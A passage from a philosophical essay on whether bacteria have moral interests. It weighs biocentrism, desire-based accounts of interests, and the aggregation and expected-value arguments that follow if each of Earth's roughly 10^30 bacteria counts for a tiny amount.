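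Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that interests depend on wishes, desires and aims, so plants have no interests. *E. coli* fails most tests of desire, so by this standard it probably has no interests either. Someone who accepts Millikan's theory could reply that a drop in active CheY is a very simple desire. Even then, killing the cell with bleach would frustrate little, since the signal concerns whether to keep swimming for the next few seconds, and nothing in the cell is a desire to be alive tomorrow.

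It is also unclear whether wants would matter without likes. David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings who have goals but never feel pleasure or pain, and thinks killing one for convenience would be monstrous. That seems right, but Vulcans are conscious of their plans and of losing them. If unconscious wants also mattered, and a simple regulating state could be a want, then stopping a thermostat from reaching its set temperature might matter morally.

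The philosopher Paul Taylor argued that a living thing can matter morally without having feelings or desires. In his 1986 book *Respect for Nature*, he described every living thing as a "teleological center of life" with a good of its own, which people can promote or damage. On this view, called biocentrism, bleach clearly harms bacteria. Taylor didn't think this was enough to show that harming them is wrong, since a person could consistently accept that a bacterium has a good of its own and deny that anyone should care about it. He tried to justify the moral claim with a general outlook on nature, in which people belong to the community of life on the same terms as other organisms and are not superior to them. He allowed people to kill dangerous organisms in self-defence, so a biocentrist can disinfect a wound.

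Singer replied that saying a plant seeks its own good is only a metaphor, and that we could equally well say a river strives to reach the sea or a guided missile's good is to blow itself up. A biocentrist can answer that a bacterium, unlike a river or a missile, builds and repairs itself. That difference is real, but it shows only that the bacterium has needs of its own. Singer could still ask why a need should matter if failing to meet it makes no difference to anyone's experience.

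Christine Korsgaard's account of animals helps explain why this objection is hard to answer. *Can bioethics bray?* quotes a passage in which she distinguishes what is functionally good for an animal from how it strikes the animal, as welcome or unwelcome, pleasant or painful. An animal needs these reactions to find what is functionally good for it. Taylor's argument establishes that bacteria have a functional good, but Thompson leaves open whether anything strikes them as good.

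Bacteria might also be valuable for reasons unrelated to their interests. Battersby (2026), in *Towards a taxonomy of microbial value*, argues that environmental ethics neglects microbes because of a bias toward larger organisms. She emphasises relationships, such as those between corals and the bacteria that help them survive heat. These are good reasons to protect communities of microbes, but they don't extend to the bacteria in the sink, and they would apply even if no microbe had any interests.

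### What if each bacterium matters very slightly?

There are roughly 10^30 bacteria on Earth. Tomasik argues that if single-celled organisms deserve even a tiny amount of moral concern, the implications could be immense. He cites one estimate that microbes account for 80 to 90% of soil metabolism, and another that animals account for less than about 5% of respiration by soil decomposers.

If each of the roughly 10^30 bacteria on Earth counts for a fraction *w* of a person, all of them together count for 10^30 × *w* people. They would equal the human population of about 8 billion if *w* were 8 × 10^−21. At that value, the roughly 4 × 10^13 bacteria a single person carries would together count for about 3 × 10^−7 of a person.

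| Weight of one bacterium, compared with a person | All bacteria on Earth | The bacteria in one person |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−12 | 10^18 people | 40 people |
| 10^−18 | 1 trillion people | 0.00004 of a person |
| 10^−21 | 1 billion people | 0.00000004 of a person |

The first row is hard to believe because it implies that if a course of antibiotics saved a patient but killed a tenth of her bacteria, the loss would be equivalent to four people dying. In the second row, her bacteria hardly matter, but the world's bacteria still count for more than a hundred times as much as humanity. Bleaching a sink would then be nothing to worry about, but changing how a continent farms its soil could be enormously important.

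Choosing a more principled moral weight doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so all bacteria together weigh about a trillion tonnes, or about 2,000 times as much as all people. Weighting by body mass would still make bacteria count for far more than we do. Weighting by number of neurons would make them count for nothing, but this assumes that only neurons can matter, which biopsychists deny.

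A tiny chance of mattering is different from mattering a tiny amount, even when the expected totals are the same. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that bacteria feel anything, and that if they do, each counts for 10^−12 of a person, so that together they count for 10^18 people. The expected total is 10^−6 × 10^18, or a trillion people, the same as in the second row. But bacteria are similar enough that probably either nearly all of them feel something or none do. The trillion then combines a 99.9999% chance that they don't matter at all with a one-in-a-million chance that they matter as much as 10^18 people.

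Some philosophers respond that we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, because otherwise any far-fetched idea could control our decisions if enough was at stake. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, for example, so even a far smaller chance that atoms feel something could outweigh our concern for bacteria and people. But the cut-off is hard to set, and anyone persuaded by Thompson's arguments may think the chance that bacteria feel something is well above one in a million.

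Others deny that tiny interests add up in this way. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks at a television station. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thought we should rescue him however many viewers there are, since none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his. By the same reasoning, no number of bacteria could outweigh a person if each bacterium had only a trivial interest at stake. Scanlon's reasoning seems right about Jones, but it is less convincing when helping the many would not harm anyone's serious interests. We might still owe bacteria something when we can help them without giving up much.

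It would be hard to know how to help bacteria, though. When a bacterial population is stable, on average one of every two new cells dies without dividing. If dying is bad for bacteria, a richer soil with more of them would contain more deaths, but also more cells growing and feeding. Nobody knows whether such a life would be good or bad on balance, so even if the calculation makes bacteria seem overwhelmingly important, we can't tell whether we should want more of them or fewer.

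The calculation also assumes that each cell is a separate subject. Tomasik suggests that a whole colony might matter more than its individual members, because bacteria coordinate through chemical signals. If the subjects were colonies of a billion cells, there would be about 10^21 of them instead of 10^30, and their total importance would depend on how much each colony's interests matter. We couldn't work that out by adding up the interests of its cells, just as we don't work out how much a person matters by adding up her cells.
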